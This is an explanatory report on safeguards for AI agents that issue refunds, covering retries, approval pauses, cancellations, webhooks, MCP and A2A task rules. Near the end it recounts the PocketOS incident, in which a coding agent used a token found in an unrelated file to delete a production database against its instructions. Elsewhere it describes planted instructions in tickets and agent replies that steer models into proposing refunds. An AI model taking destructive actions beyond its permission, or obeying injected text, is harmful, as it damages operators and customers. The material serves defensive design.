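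The schedules they describe also leave out the case where a request is lost before it reaches the provider. A policy that never resends would then leave the customer unpaid, so the shop needs both a lookup and a safe way to resend.

Marla and Bhatnagar also tested parts of InfinityOS, a product of their employer, Arya.ai, using stand-ins for its databases. None of the six recovery cases repeated a payment, and one stayed unresolved because the provider offered no lookup. These tests don't show how the full product behaves.

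### Remembering what an approval has already paid for

A single-use permit doesn't prevent a second payment if the system will issue another permit for the same approval. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user approves a $500 transfer. The system issues a single-use permit and the transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement is lost. The agent repeats the request, receives a new permit and sends another $500, even though each permit works only once, as intended.

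The CapLease design keeps a lasting record of the exact action, the user's confirmation and how many times the action may happen. The system matches a repeated request to this record and grants no new allowance. Just before a payment, it marks the allowance as "prepared" and creates an idempotency key from the record. After a crash, it continues with that key.

In the earlier test of uncertain results, agents made 4,036 repeat proposals. A system that tracked only which permits had been used issued a new permit for each proposal, while CapLease issued none. An ordinary server with the same records did equally well, so the protection comes from the records, not the format of the permit. The protection also requires a provider that honours keys. When Xu and colleagues removed support for keys, a crash between the payment and its receipt could still cause a duplicate payment.

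The record also has to match a repeated action to the original when the agent describes it differently. Rules written for each tool cut the share of equivalent calls that passed as new actions from 13.9% to 0.9%. For refunds, the shop could treat "$80" and "8,000 cents" on the same order as the same amount.

CapLease lets recovery continue after someone withdraws permission if the system had already marked the payment as prepared. In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar require current permission for every repeat, although they accept that other designs may set a different rule. The shop should use the stricter rule, as it does for queued payments. Under CapLease's rule, if the first request never reached the provider, the retry would make the payment for the first time after the manager had suspended the agent.

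### A retry procedure for the $80 refund

At 3:00 p.m., the refund service approves the toaster refund and sends it. The connection drops before the acknowledgement arrives. Five seconds later the manager suspends the agent, and after another 25 seconds the request times out. The service should follow this procedure:

1. Before the first attempt, save the exact refund, its permanent number, the decision that allowed it, one idempotency key and the time. Mark the refund as "sending", so that a crash leaves a record that a request may have gone out.
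2. If no clear answer arrives, mark the outcome as unknown, keep the $80 reserved and report "unknown" to the agent.
3. Check for a saved reply, then look up the refund at the provider, using the service's own permission to read. Match the permanent number as well as the amount, because an employee may have issued a different $80 refund on the same order. If the refund is there, record it as paid and stop.
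4. If the lookup finds nothing, establish whether the earlier request could still take effect. Rule this out only if the provider confirms that the request will never run, or if its guaranteed time limit has passed and a fresh lookup is still empty.
5. Before sending again, run the whole policy check as of now, for the original agent. If the check refuses, don't send.
6. If the check allows it, send the same details with the same key while the provider still remembers that key. If the provider doesn't accept keys, send again only after ruling out the earlier request in step 4.
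7. When the key's guaranteed lifetime ends, stop sending. Ask a person to settle the outcome with the provider, and keep the money reserved until then.

If the provider paid before the connection dropped, the procedure ends at step 3. The service finds the refund and moves the $80 from "reserved" to "paid". The suspension makes no difference, because the agent had permission when the request went out and the service doesn't need to send another.

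If the lookup finds no result, the original request may still be on its way. The check in step 5 blocks a retry because the agent is suspended, so the service keeps the $80 reserved and repeats the lookup later.

A supervisor can approve the refund herself if she doesn't want the customer to wait. The service records her as the new principal but sends the request with the original key, so the provider still pays only once if the original request arrives late. The service should keep her name in the shop's own records and out of the request, because a provider like Stripe would reject the original key if the request's details had changed. With Stripe's 24-hour limit, she has until 3 p.m. the next day.

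## Approval pauses, parallel steps, cancellations and timeouts

When an agent runs several steps at once, a supervisor can reject a refund that has already been sent. For example, a developer might build a workflow with one step that asks the supervisor for approval and another that sends the $140 refund, but forget to make the second wait for the first. The framework may then run both together, and the customer has the money while the supervisor's screen still shows "waiting for approval".

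A milder version of this problem can occur even when the workflow contains no mistake. In one turn, the support agent proposes the $140 refund and an email telling the customer that the money is on its way. Only the refund needs approval, so the framework pauses it and sends the email. An hour later, the supervisor rejects the refund, but the customer has already received the email promising it.

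### What an operator expects of a pause

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for people who build agents, sorts actions into three levels. An agent can take safe, reversible actions freely. It can take recoverable actions, such as sending an email, if it notifies the user. It must wait for explicit approval before it deletes data or sends money.

*Stop Means Stop*, a July 2026 preprint by Sajjad Khan, turns the operator's expectation into four rules:

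1. Between the pause and the decision, no action in the run that needs approval takes effect.
2. A rejected action never takes effect.
3. When a run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
4. Once the caller has seen that a run was cancelled or timed out, nothing more from that run takes effect.

An action takes effect at its commit point, so a program may still prepare a refund during the approval pause. The rules don't require anyone to reach a decision.

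No framework has a formal specification that guarantees these rules. Khan infers them from the names of the controls and from documentation. For example, LangGraph's documentation describes a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", which seems to mean pausing the whole run rather than one branch.

By contrast, *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system in which the agent continues with other tasks while one call waits for approval, so that a single risky action doesn't hold up everything else. In that system, sending the email early would be normal behaviour.

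### Results from six frameworks

Khan tested the frameworks with small programs that contained no language model. Each effect added an entry to a log, which showed whether the effect happened before or after the approval decision. In the main test, one step asked for approval while a parallel step produced an effect.

| Framework and version | Parallel effect during the pause | Effect repeated after resuming | Cancelled tool on a separate thread | Cancelled asynchronous tool | Timeout |
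|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Clean | Fails |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Fails | Clean | Fails | – | Clean |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Fails | Clean | Fails | Clean | Fails |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Fails | Clean | Fails | Clean | Clean, or refuses the setup |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No gate to test | – | Fails | – | Reports the timeout only after the effect |
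| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Fails | Fails | – | Fails | Fails |

A dash means the test didn't apply or Khan didn't run it. CrewAI collects human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no gate before execution. The other five let the parallel effect through, and a later rejection could not undo it. LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph, so the five represent four independent designs.

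The clean cells show that frameworks can avoid some of these faults. The LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks keep completed work when a run resumes. LangGraph restarts the paused step from its beginning, so any side effect that comes before the approval request in that step happens twice. LangGraph's documentation warns about this.

### Which parallel actions get through

LangGraph runs a workflow in rounds, and in each round all ready steps run together. An approval request prevents the next round from starting, but the current round finishes.

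Khan confirmed this with 1,000 random workflows of three to eight steps, each with one approval request and one to three effects:

| Position of the effect | Happened during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel to the approval request, in the same round | 577 of 577 |
| On a parallel branch, but in a later round | 0 of 331 |
| After the approval request on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

The round ended before LangGraph returned control to any program that could deliver a decision, so even an instant rejection would have come too late.

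The last row makes the result less alarming than "five out of five frameworks" sounds, because every effect that a workflow placed after the approval request waited for the decision. Only effects running in parallel with the request went ahead without it, so a $140 refund placed after its own request would have waited too. However, a developer can easily misplace a step. If someone later removes the link between "ask the supervisor" and "send the refund", both steps may run in the same round, and LangGraph will run them without an error.

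### How often it happens with real models

A live test used three tasks and four models, with 300 runs per model. When a model proposed the risky action in the same turn as a harmless lookup, the test ran a LangGraph workflow that put the approval request on one branch and the risky action on another.

| Model | Risky action during the pause | With SoundGate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
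| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 | 0 of 1,200 |

SoundGate, Khan's own gate, runs outside the framework. Without it, the risky action took effect every time a model proposed this combination, because the workflow placed the approval request alongside the action instead of before it. The test therefore measures how often models propose such combinations, not how often approvals fail in deployed systems.

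Khan chose the three tasks because they tended to produce the failure, so 215 in 1,200 may not be a typical rate. Across all ten tasks in an earlier test, which he also wrote, GPT-4o proposed the combination in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%.

On tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark that other researchers wrote, GPT-4o and Claude never combined a harmless lookup with an action that would need approval in the same turn. They took 431 turns with tool calls, 71 of which included an action that would need approval. The models usually looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. GPT-4o proposed two or more changes together in nine of its 52 turns that included an action needing approval, but Claude never did.

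Khan collected 13 direct public reports of failed stop controls. Five concerned several approvals open at once, six concerned repeated work after a resume, and two concerned cancellation. None described an action taking effect while someone was still deciding whether to approve it. Operators may have missed such cases or blamed the tool, but that is speculation.

The work is also a preprint by one independent researcher, who tested his own repair. He got the same results when he repeated the framework tests in at least three environments, but another team still needs to check them.

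Other results suggest that the risk depends heavily on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent changes, such as installing a new version and announcing it, the model proposed both in one turn in all 500 runs. Refunding a customer and then messaging them is a similar job. Planted instructions can also lead models to propose a change alongside other calls in the same turn. When a support ticket contained a hidden request for a refund, GPT-4o proposed the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in seven and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none.

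The fault therefore exists in these versions and is probably rare in simple support work, but nobody has measured how often it happens in production. The shop shouldn't rely on a model's tendency to make one change at a time, because the next model might behave differently.

### Serialise, leak or admit

*Stop Means Stop* argues that a framework has only three ways to handle a parallel effect. The argument assumes that branches of one step can run at the same time, each with its own effects. It also assumes that an approval request stops only its own branch, and that nobody can deliver the decision until the step ends. If an approval request and another effect share a step, one of the following must happen:

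- **Serialise:** the framework holds back every other effect in the step until the decision.
- **Leak:** another effect happens during the pause.
- **Admit each effect separately:** a component outside the step's schedule decides on each effect just before it happens.

If nothing delays the other effect until the approval decision, it can happen even if approval is later refused. If the framework's own schedule delays it, the framework has serialised the step. Otherwise, a separate component must be delaying it.

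Both assumptions hold for the tested frameworks, but a developer can remove either one by serialising steps. The agent that comes with tau-bench keeps only the first tool call of each turn, so no calls run in parallel. A framework could also check all the proposed calls for any that need approval before starting the others.

Serialising slows the system less than it might seem to, because only changes have to wait and lookups can still run in parallel. It may be the simplest fix for a shop whose supervisors answer within a minute. But if the supervisor doesn't answer until the next morning, the customer's unrelated change of address also waits overnight.

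Admitting each effect separately avoids that delay. The shop can allow the address change and hold the refund, because each action follows its own rule. Khan accepts that a framework could do this itself, without a separate program. He favors an external gate for practical reasons, since one gate can serve several frameworks and an update to any of them won't remove it.

### The same tests on Temporal

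Khan ran the same kinds of test on Temporal server 1.31.2, a system for resuming long-running programs that a company might move its agents to. Temporal fixed only one of the four problems.

An effect that came before the approval request happened exactly once, even when a new worker had to replay the whole history, because Temporal had recorded the result and returned it instead of repeating the action. But an effect on a parallel branch still happened while the workflow's status was "awaiting decision". This doesn't contradict Temporal's documentation, which gives no indication that waiting on one branch pauses the others.

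Temporal delivers a cancellation when it replies to a tool's heartbeat, a regular signal that the tool is still running, so cancellation worked only for tools that sent heartbeats. A tool without heartbeats finished its action after the caller had seen the cancellation. A tool that ran past its deadline also finished its action after Temporal had reported the timeout.

Adding SoundGate to Temporal stopped the parallel effect. An engineer building a new system might still choose Temporal for its protection against repeats, but would need to add a gate for approvals.

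### How SoundGate handles an action

SoundGate is a separate program, and a short wrapper of about 20 lines connects each framework's tools to it. Before a tool acts, the wrapper submits the action with the number of the run, a key that identifies the action within that run, and a mark if it needs approval. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
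2. If SoundGate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected this action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only after SoundGate releases the held action. Approval releases the action unless someone has already cancelled the run, and rejection blocks it permanently. Cancelling a run also discards everything SoundGate was holding for it.

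Under Rule 5, SoundGate can hold only marked actions during a pause, not the whole run, so it would release the email promising $140 immediately unless the shop had marked emails as needing approval. The live test had no leaks because SoundGate treated the risky actions as needing approval. A simpler fix for the shop is to send the email only after the refund service reports that the provider has paid.

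If nobody answers an approval request, SoundGate holds the action indefinitely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests resending the notification, going ahead with a safe default, or stopping. For a refund, the safe default is to refuse it. Khan tested a timer that rejects an action when its deadline passes, and the rejection stood even when a valid approval arrived later.

SoundGate also needs several things from the system around it:

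- **Every action has to reach it.** To guard against forgotten wrappers, Khan also ran the Python frameworks in an environment whose only network connection led to SoundGate. An unwrapped tool then got a network error, which a developer would notice. Actions through shared files or memory needed separate restrictions.
- **Keys have to stay the same when a step repeats**, as with a payment provider's idempotency keys.
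- **Someone else has to catch duplicates across runs.** SoundGate allows the same key in two different runs. If the customer opens a new chat and asks for the same refund, only the refund service's permanent number will reveal the repeat.
- **A released action may not have happened.** If the refund tool crashes after the release but before the payment, SoundGate refuses the second attempt as a duplicate. The shop then needs an outcome lookup to find out whether the customer still needs the money.

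The gate's logic has had unusually thorough testing. Khan proved its main rules on a mathematical model, then compared the real program with that model over 12 million random operations and found no difference. The work also uncovered bugs, including one in an early version that allowed a held action to be released twice if the tool resubmitted it without the approval mark. This testing does not help with actions that bypass the gate.

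There is less evidence that the gate does not interfere with ordinary work. In 20 tau-bench conversations with automatic approval, SoundGate released all 20 changes the agent submitted, typically adding about a millisecond to each.

### Cancellations and timeouts

Suppose an employee sees the agent working on the wrong order and clicks "stop". The framework shows the run as cancelled, but an $80 refund still goes out two seconds later.

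Whether a tool keeps running after cancellation can depend on how the programmer wrote it. A Python program can run a tool as an asynchronous function, which pauses at certain points and can stop there, or on a separate thread, which continues even after the framework has stopped waiting for it. In the framework tests, tools on separate threads kept running after cancellation in all five Python frameworks. Asynchronous tools stopped properly in the three where Khan tested them. JavaScript can't interrupt asynchronous work in the same way, so asynchronous tools in LangGraph.js also kept running.

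The employee can't see any of this from the stop button. Two tools may have the same label on her screen even though only one of them stops.

Timeouts varied more:

- **LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework** had no timeout of their own for a run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program. The program reported a timeout, and the effect happened afterwards. LangGraph.js also failed this test.
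- **CrewAI** kept the caller waiting past the deadline and reported the timeout only after the tool had finished and its effect had happened.
- **OpenAI Agents SDK** stopped asynchronous tools properly. It refused to put its timeout on a synchronous tool, which can't stop partway, so the developer learns of the problem before anything runs.
- **LlamaIndex Workflows** passed the test.

OpenAI's refusal is a good model for other frameworks, because a missing timeout is safer than one that people wrongly trust.

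Two of the 13 public reports describe cancellation failures of this kind. In one, part of a LangGraph workflow did not stop when its run was cancelled. In the other, a LlamaIndex program ran to completion after a cancellation or timeout, much as in Khan's test. The evidence from real use is therefore stronger for these failures than for parallel effects during a pause.

The shop can't make every tool stop, but it can refuse requests from a cancelled tool. Each request to the refund service should include the run's number. When the employee clicks "stop", the system should record the cancellation at the refund service before telling her that the run has stopped. Otherwise, a refund can be issued after she sees the message but before the cancellation is recorded.

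SoundGate's first rule works this way, and it blocked the late effects in all six frameworks. It didn't make CrewAI report the timeout any sooner. The tool kept running and the caller kept waiting, but the action had no effect.

If a refund request is already on its way to the payment provider when the employee clicks "stop", her screen should show "stopped, one refund unresolved" instead of "cancelled". The service should treat that refund like any other with an unknown outcome.

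### Binding an approval to one action

Even if the system pauses for approval as intended, it can issue the wrong refund if the action changes before it runs. SoundGate doesn't necessarily prevent this, because its record of an action contains a run number, a key and the approval mark, but no amount. If the developer builds the key from the order number, a $410 refund has the same key as the $140 refund the supervisor approved.

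Many approval systems are even less specific. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent products, reports that LangChain's approval function ties a request to the tool, not to the exact command. Permission to use the refund tool is much broader than permission to refund $140 on order 5512 to the original card.

European payment rules are stricter for remote payments, requiring the code that confirms a payment to be linked to the amount and the payee, so that changing either one invalidates the code. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) apply the same idea to agents. They audited ten agent runtimes and could measure eight of them on this point. In four, what ran could change after the approval. Three passed, and one resisted changes made through its resume function but not those made directly in its database.

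In five runtimes, an approval also worked a second time if someone restored the run to an earlier state. These runtimes stored the record of the approval's use in the run's state, so restoring an earlier state erased that record.

The audit tested each runtime's documented approval function, and a careful developer can add protection around it. The remedy that Kodathala and colleagues propose would work like this in the shop:

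1. When the agent proposes the $140 refund, the refund service stores the complete action and computes its digest from every detail.
2. The service builds the supervisor's screen from the stored action. If it shows the agent's own explanation at all, it labels it as untrusted.
3. The supervisor's approval covers the digest, a random number that the service never reuses, and an expiry time, such as one hour later.
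4. When the agent returns with the approval, the service checks all three. In one indivisible step, it marks the approval as used, outside the run's saved state.
5. The service sends the refund it stored. If the agent has supplied different details, the service refuses.

Step 5 matters even if the digests match, because it means the service never needs to trust the agent's second copy of the action. *Agent-First Tool API* also stores the full call and resumes from it. The service must still check the stored action against the digest that the supervisor approved, as it does for a queued job.

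When an approval expires, the system should send the refund back to the supervisor rather than extend the approval automatically. The refund service should still run its last check before paying, even if the approval is valid.

Parallel steps also let an agent ask for many approvals at once. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this in seven runtimes. None of the seven set a limit, and in five of them a single turn produced 20 open requests. A supervisor facing 20 requests may start approving them without reading. Their design shows one request per session at a time and blocks the requester after three refusals, but they found that this reduces an attacker's chances without eliminating them.

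*The Hitchhiker's Guide*, by contrast, recommends presenting related requests together for routine work, so that users don't tire of interruptions. The shop can do this safely if each refund on the screen keeps its own digest and approval. "Approve all" should then create one approval for each refund on the list, and none for any refund the agent adds later.

Separate records also help when the framework loses an approval. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested parallel approvals in version 2.14.0 of Google's Agent Development Kit and found that an approved action could fail to run. If the supervisor approves two refunds and only one goes out, the shop should be able to see which customer is still waiting and refund that customer without refunding the other twice.

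## Callbacks and webhooks

The shop's rule is to refund a cancelled order only after the card payment has settled, which takes one to three days. The shop could check with the payment provider every hour, which is called polling, or register a web address where the provider sends a message as soon as the payment settles. This message is a webhook, a callback that arrives as a web request, and it starts a program that refunds the order.

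Unlike polling, where the shop starts every exchange, a webhook adds an entry point to the shop's systems, because its address has to accept requests from the internet. The provider has no customer or employee account, so developers usually exempt the address from the login that people go through, and any policy code attached to that login doesn't run. A hook in the agent framework doesn't run either, because no model has made a tool call. The message goes straight to a program that can issue refunds. If that program checks nothing itself, anyone who learns the address can start a refund by sending a message in the expected format.

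### Five checks on one message

The program should check each message in this order:

1. **Who sent it?** The provider and the shop share a secret key. The provider uses it to compute a signature from the text of the message, and the shop repeats the calculation. The shop should use the text exactly as it arrived, because software that reads and rewrites a message can change its spacing and break the match.
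2. **Is it fresh?** The signed text includes the time of sending, and the shop refuses anything older than, say, five minutes. If the time were outside the signed text, anyone with an old message could change the time. A provider that retries hours later has to sign the message again with a new time.
3. **Does it answer a request that is still pending?** The shop compares the payment number, order number, amount and currency with its own record of what it is waiting for.
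4. **Has the shop already used it?** The program records each message number and refuses to act on it twice.
5. **Is the action it triggers allowed?** The program sends the refund to the refund service, which runs the full policy check.

Each check can stop a message that the others might miss:

| Check | Message it stops |
|---|---|
| Signature | An outsider sends "payment settled" for a real cancelled order, with all the right numbers. The shop would refund a payment that may never arrive. |
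| Timestamp | A faulty relay delivers a genuine message four days late, after the customer's bank has reversed the payment. |
| Pending request | A customer has two $90 orders and cancels the second. The payment for the first one settles, but the program searches by customer name and finds the cancelled order. |
| Earlier use | The provider delivers the same message twice within a second, before the program has finished with the first copy. |
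| Policy check | A genuine message arrives for an item that an employee has already refunded. |

The checks overlap somewhat. Looking up the payment with the provider before refunding would also catch the first two messages. The refund service's permanent number for each refund would prevent a double payment in the fourth case, but not a second email to the customer.

In the last case, a genuine, correctly delivered message triggers a second refund. Suppose a customer pays $180 for two kettles and cancels one. She phones the next day, and an employee refunds $90 through the dashboard without waiting for the payment to settle. On the third day the payment settles and the provider sends its message. The signature is valid, the message is seconds old, and the shop hasn't processed it before. The dashboard doesn't update the callback program's records, so the cancellation is still pending there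 and the program requests another $90. The provider would pay it, since the two refunds together don't exceed the original $180.

The refund service can reject the second refund if it records which item each refund covers. It should also treat whoever cancelled the order as the principal. The provider can confirm that the money arrived, but it has no authority over whether the shop refunds that money. If the cancelled item cost $140, the refund still needs a supervisor's approval.

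The program should save the message number and the refund job in one database transaction, and only then confirm receipt to the provider. If it confirmed first and then crashed, the provider wouldn't send the message again and the customer might never get her money.

### Web shops that trusted the wrong payment

The third and fourth checks have a long history. *How to Shop for Free Online* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) examined websites that accepted payments through outside services such as PayPal, Amazon Payments and Google Checkout. It found flaws in popular shop software, including NopCommerce and Interspire, in stores such as Buy.com and JR.com, and in one of the payment services.

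A shopper could buy an item at an arbitrarily low price, pay for one item and get others free, or avoid paying altogether, according to a later grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding. The researchers blamed the complexity of the three-way exchange between the shopper, the shop and the payment service, The Register (2011) reported. Each holds only part of the information about a purchase, so the shop has to check that the parts agree.

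These effects suggest that most of the missing checks were ones that match a payment to an order. Comparing the amount paid with the price would reveal an arbitrarily low payment, and checking whether a payment had already been used for another order would reveal a second use. Checking for a valid signature wouldn't be enough, because a genuine payment of the wrong amount can have one.

Wang and colleagues reported the flaws to the affected companies, which acknowledged them and worked with the researchers on fixes. The researchers also cancelled their test purchases or returned the goods. One of the researchers asked whether a shopper could place a $1 order and a $10 order, cancel the $1 order and get $10 back. He didn't claim that this worked anywhere. A shop can prevent it by tying each refund to the payment it reverses.

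### Long-running tasks in the Model Context Protocol

Agents also have to wait for results when a tool takes minutes or hours. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) handles this mainly by polling. With *Tasks*, an extension for MCP version 2026-07-28, a server can answer a tool call with a task ID instead of a result. The agent's program uses the ID to fetch the result later, supply any input the tool needs, or cancel the work. The program can also subscribe to updates.

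In the shop, the refund tool might return a task ID while a $140 refund waits for approval. If the server checked only the ID, anyone who had it could read the result, cancel the refund or answer the approval request.

*SEP-2663* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026), the accepted proposal behind the extension, requires the server to verify, for every request about a task, who is asking and whether they may access that task. But the extension's own text omits this rule and requires only that task IDs be hard to guess. It also lets servers use an ID as a bearer token, which gives access to whoever holds it.

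The security company Mindgard found in *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026) that the extension repeats three of the proposal's four security points word for word but omits the fourth. The proposal is now a historical record that refers readers to the current specification for binding rules, so a server could comply with the extension without checking whose task it is returning. Mindgard believes the omission was unintentional and has reported it to the maintainers.

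MCP's core rules require a server to verify that the caller's access token was issued for that server. This check alone doesn't stop the server from giving one customer's result to another customer who also has a valid token.

Chang and McCaffrey explain that the protocol doesn't prescribe one way to tie a task to its requester because servers have different permission systems, and some can't link a task to a particular caller at all. The new version of MCP also removed sessions, which could have provided that link. The proposal drops the command for listing tasks because a server that can't tell callers apart might show one caller another's tasks.

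Some of the extension's other rules resemble the checks on a webhook:

| Subject | Rule in the MCP extension | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Task IDs | The server makes them too hard for outsiders to guess | Mandatory |
| Questions to the user | The server never uses the same label for two questions in one task | Mandatory |
| Answers | The server ignores answers to questions that are not open | Recommended |
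| Cancellation | The server acknowledges a valid request | Mandatory |
| Cancellation | The server actually stops the work | Optional |

Even if its software vendor doesn't apply the missing rule, the shop should have its refund server store the principal with each task and compare it with the authenticated caller on every request, including subscriptions. Mindgard also recommends returning the same error for someone else's task as for one that doesn't exist, and limiting a task's lifetime to that of the credential behind it. These precautions matter because task IDs can end up in logs, support tickets and the model's context.

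The supervisor should approve the exact $140 refund on the refund service's screen, as with any other held action. The approval shouldn't go through the task, because the agent's own program delivers the answers.

### Push notifications between agents

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets one agent hand work to another. For example, the shop's agent could ask a courier company's agent to trace a missing parcel. Tracing may take a day, so the shop registers a webhook, and the courier's agent sends a push notification to it when something changes.

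Version 1.0.0 of A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets several mandatory rules for the agent that does the work, in this case the courier's:

- It must reject requests with missing or invalid credentials.
- It must return an authorization error if the caller lacks permission, without revealing the existence of anything the caller may not access.
- When it lists tasks, it must include only those the authenticated caller may see.
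- It must keep a webhook registration until the task ends or the client deletes it, and must send nothing more after a deletion.
- It must refuse to show a registration to a client without access to it.

Unlike MCP, A2A keeps the command for listing tasks and requires servers to restrict what the command returns. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, adds that a task ID alone should not grant access.

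These rules control who can get information from the courier's agent, but the shop also needs to know whether a notification really came from the courier. A registration can include a token for the shop to check and credentials for the courier's agent to present, but both are optional according to A2A Protocol's *Streaming and Asynchronous Operations for Long-Running Tasks*. Svix, a company that sells webhook services, notes that version 1.0 of the protocol doesn't require agents to sign their notifications.

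A token shows that the sender knew a secret, but unlike a signature, it doesn't protect the contents or time of the message from changes. Anyone who copies a token from a log can attach it to any message. Ghumare recommends a different token for each registration, which limits a stolen token to one task. He also notes that agents must attempt each delivery at least once and may send duplicates, so the shop has to recognise repeats here too.

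According to the A2A guide, the client typically requests the full task from the other agent after verifying a notification. This step makes up for much of this weakness. If the shop always does this, using an address and credentials it already trusts, and acts only on what the courier's agent returns, a forged "parcel lost" notification can at most cause an unnecessary lookup.

### Why a returned result is only data

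Even a genuine result can lead an agent to do something it shouldn't. Suppose the courier's agent replies, "Parcel lost. The customer is also owed $60 for express delivery, please refund it." The shop has verified the sender, and the reply answers a pending request. The shop's model reads this text and may well propose a $60 refund.

The courier's report of what happened to the parcel can't authorise the shop to pay anyone. The refund is a new tool call with its own amount and reason, so it needs its own policy check against what the shop's agent is authorised to do. Neither the permission to ask about the parcel nor an earlier approval to refund the kettle covers this new call.

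The same applies to agents within one company. Archestra's *The A2A protocol in 5 bullet points* recommends treating messages from a colleague's agent as untrusted data, because that agent might have read a page with planted instructions. Both protocols have rules that support this. MCP's extension requires programs to treat a question that arrives through a task with the same caution as one that arrives directly, because a task is "not a higher-trust channel". In A2A, an agent can pause a task and mark it as needing authorization. Ghumare notes that this status doesn't authorize anything by itself, and that a credential obtained during one pause may not cover later messages in the same task.

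A2A also lets developers add extensions, which could become another way around policy checks. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) reports that the protocol's guide forbids extensions from bypassing an agent's primary security controls and requires developers to treat outside extension data as untrusted. If the courier's agent attached a field called "refund approved", the shop would have to ignore it when deciding whether to pay.

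A policy check on the $60 refund has to cover more than the amount, because $60 is below the $100 limit and probably fits under the daily cap. The refund service can compare the request with the order and refuse it if the customer never paid for express delivery. If she did pay, only a check near the agent can detect that the courier's message, not the customer, prompted the refund. That check should hold the refund until someone at the shop confirms that the customer is owed the money.

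## Admin interfaces, old endpoints and emergency access

An employee who confirms that a customer is owed $60 will probably issue the refund from the staff dashboard. Staff start two of the shop's seven refund routes by hand, the dashboard and the maintenance script. Companies often put fewer checks on such routes than on the ones customers use.

The developers thought the dashboard didn't need a check because they built it for a few trusted employees who knew the refund rules. The maintenance script is two years old and may predate the $100 rule.

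A third reason is harder to notice because the check exists but runs only in the web page. Suppose the dashboard disables its refund button above $100 until a supervisor signs in, but the program behind the page accepts any refund request with a valid key. An employee using the dashboard has to wait for the supervisor, while a script or agent with the key can send the request directly, without approval.

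Login rules can have the same gap. Railway, a cloud company that runs customers' programs and databases, lets a customer require a second login step from every team member. According to Releasebot's *Railway Release Notes*, API tokens, the secret strings that programs use instead of logging in, still work without that step. This is normal because a program can't type in a code from a phone, but it means tokens need their own limits.

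### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms and kept its database on Railway. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that database on 24 April 2026, the date given in AI Incident Database's *Railway API*.

The next day, the founder, Jer Crane, published his account, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it found a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage area that holds a database.

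The agent looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave access to the rest of Railway's API, including deletion. The agent sent one request, which deleted the production volume and its attached backups in nine seconds. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested.

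The agent's request is not in doubt, because Crane and Railway both published it. Its reasons are less certain. In a "confession" that Crane asked for afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is new text, not a record of how it made the choice. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot.

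On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild those records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

### Where the founder and Railway disagree

Railway's statement, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the main point, that the API carried out the deletion immediately and offered no way to undo it. In the dashboard, the same action started a 48-hour wait during which the customer could change their mind.

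The two accounts differ on other points:

| Subject | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource | Narrower tokens existed, but this one covered the whole account, and the page for creating it didn't make the choice obvious |
| Backups | They were in the same volume and disappeared with it | Railway also keeps off-site copies, and the deletion made the backups look unavailable |
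| Recovery | After more than 30 hours, Railway couldn't say whether it was possible | Railway recovered the database, and the customer has all its data |

Crane overstates his complaint about tokens, but it holds for the limit that mattered most, which is on the operations a token can perform. Railway's *Public API* describes tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for one environment within a project, but none limited to a particular operation, such as changing domains. If PocketOS was managing the domains of its live site, even the narrowest of these tokens would have needed access to the production environment, and could probably have deleted the volume there. Only the permissions that users grant to outside apps are more detailed.

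Both accounts of the backups can be true. The ordinary backups did depend on the volume. Railway still warns about this in its database guide and recommends separate exports in case a volume is lost. Railway doesn't explain which copy it used for the recovery.

The reports on recovery conflict mainly because they cover different days. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup, which left large gaps. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* presents this as the final result, and a summary marked as AI-generated in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss". By 27 April, however, Crane had posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data were back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*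 (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". The later reports supersede the earlier ones, so the lasting harm was a weekend without recent records and the work of repairing them. Railway claims that every record came back, but no outsider appears to have checked this.

### A known gap in a "legacy" endpoint

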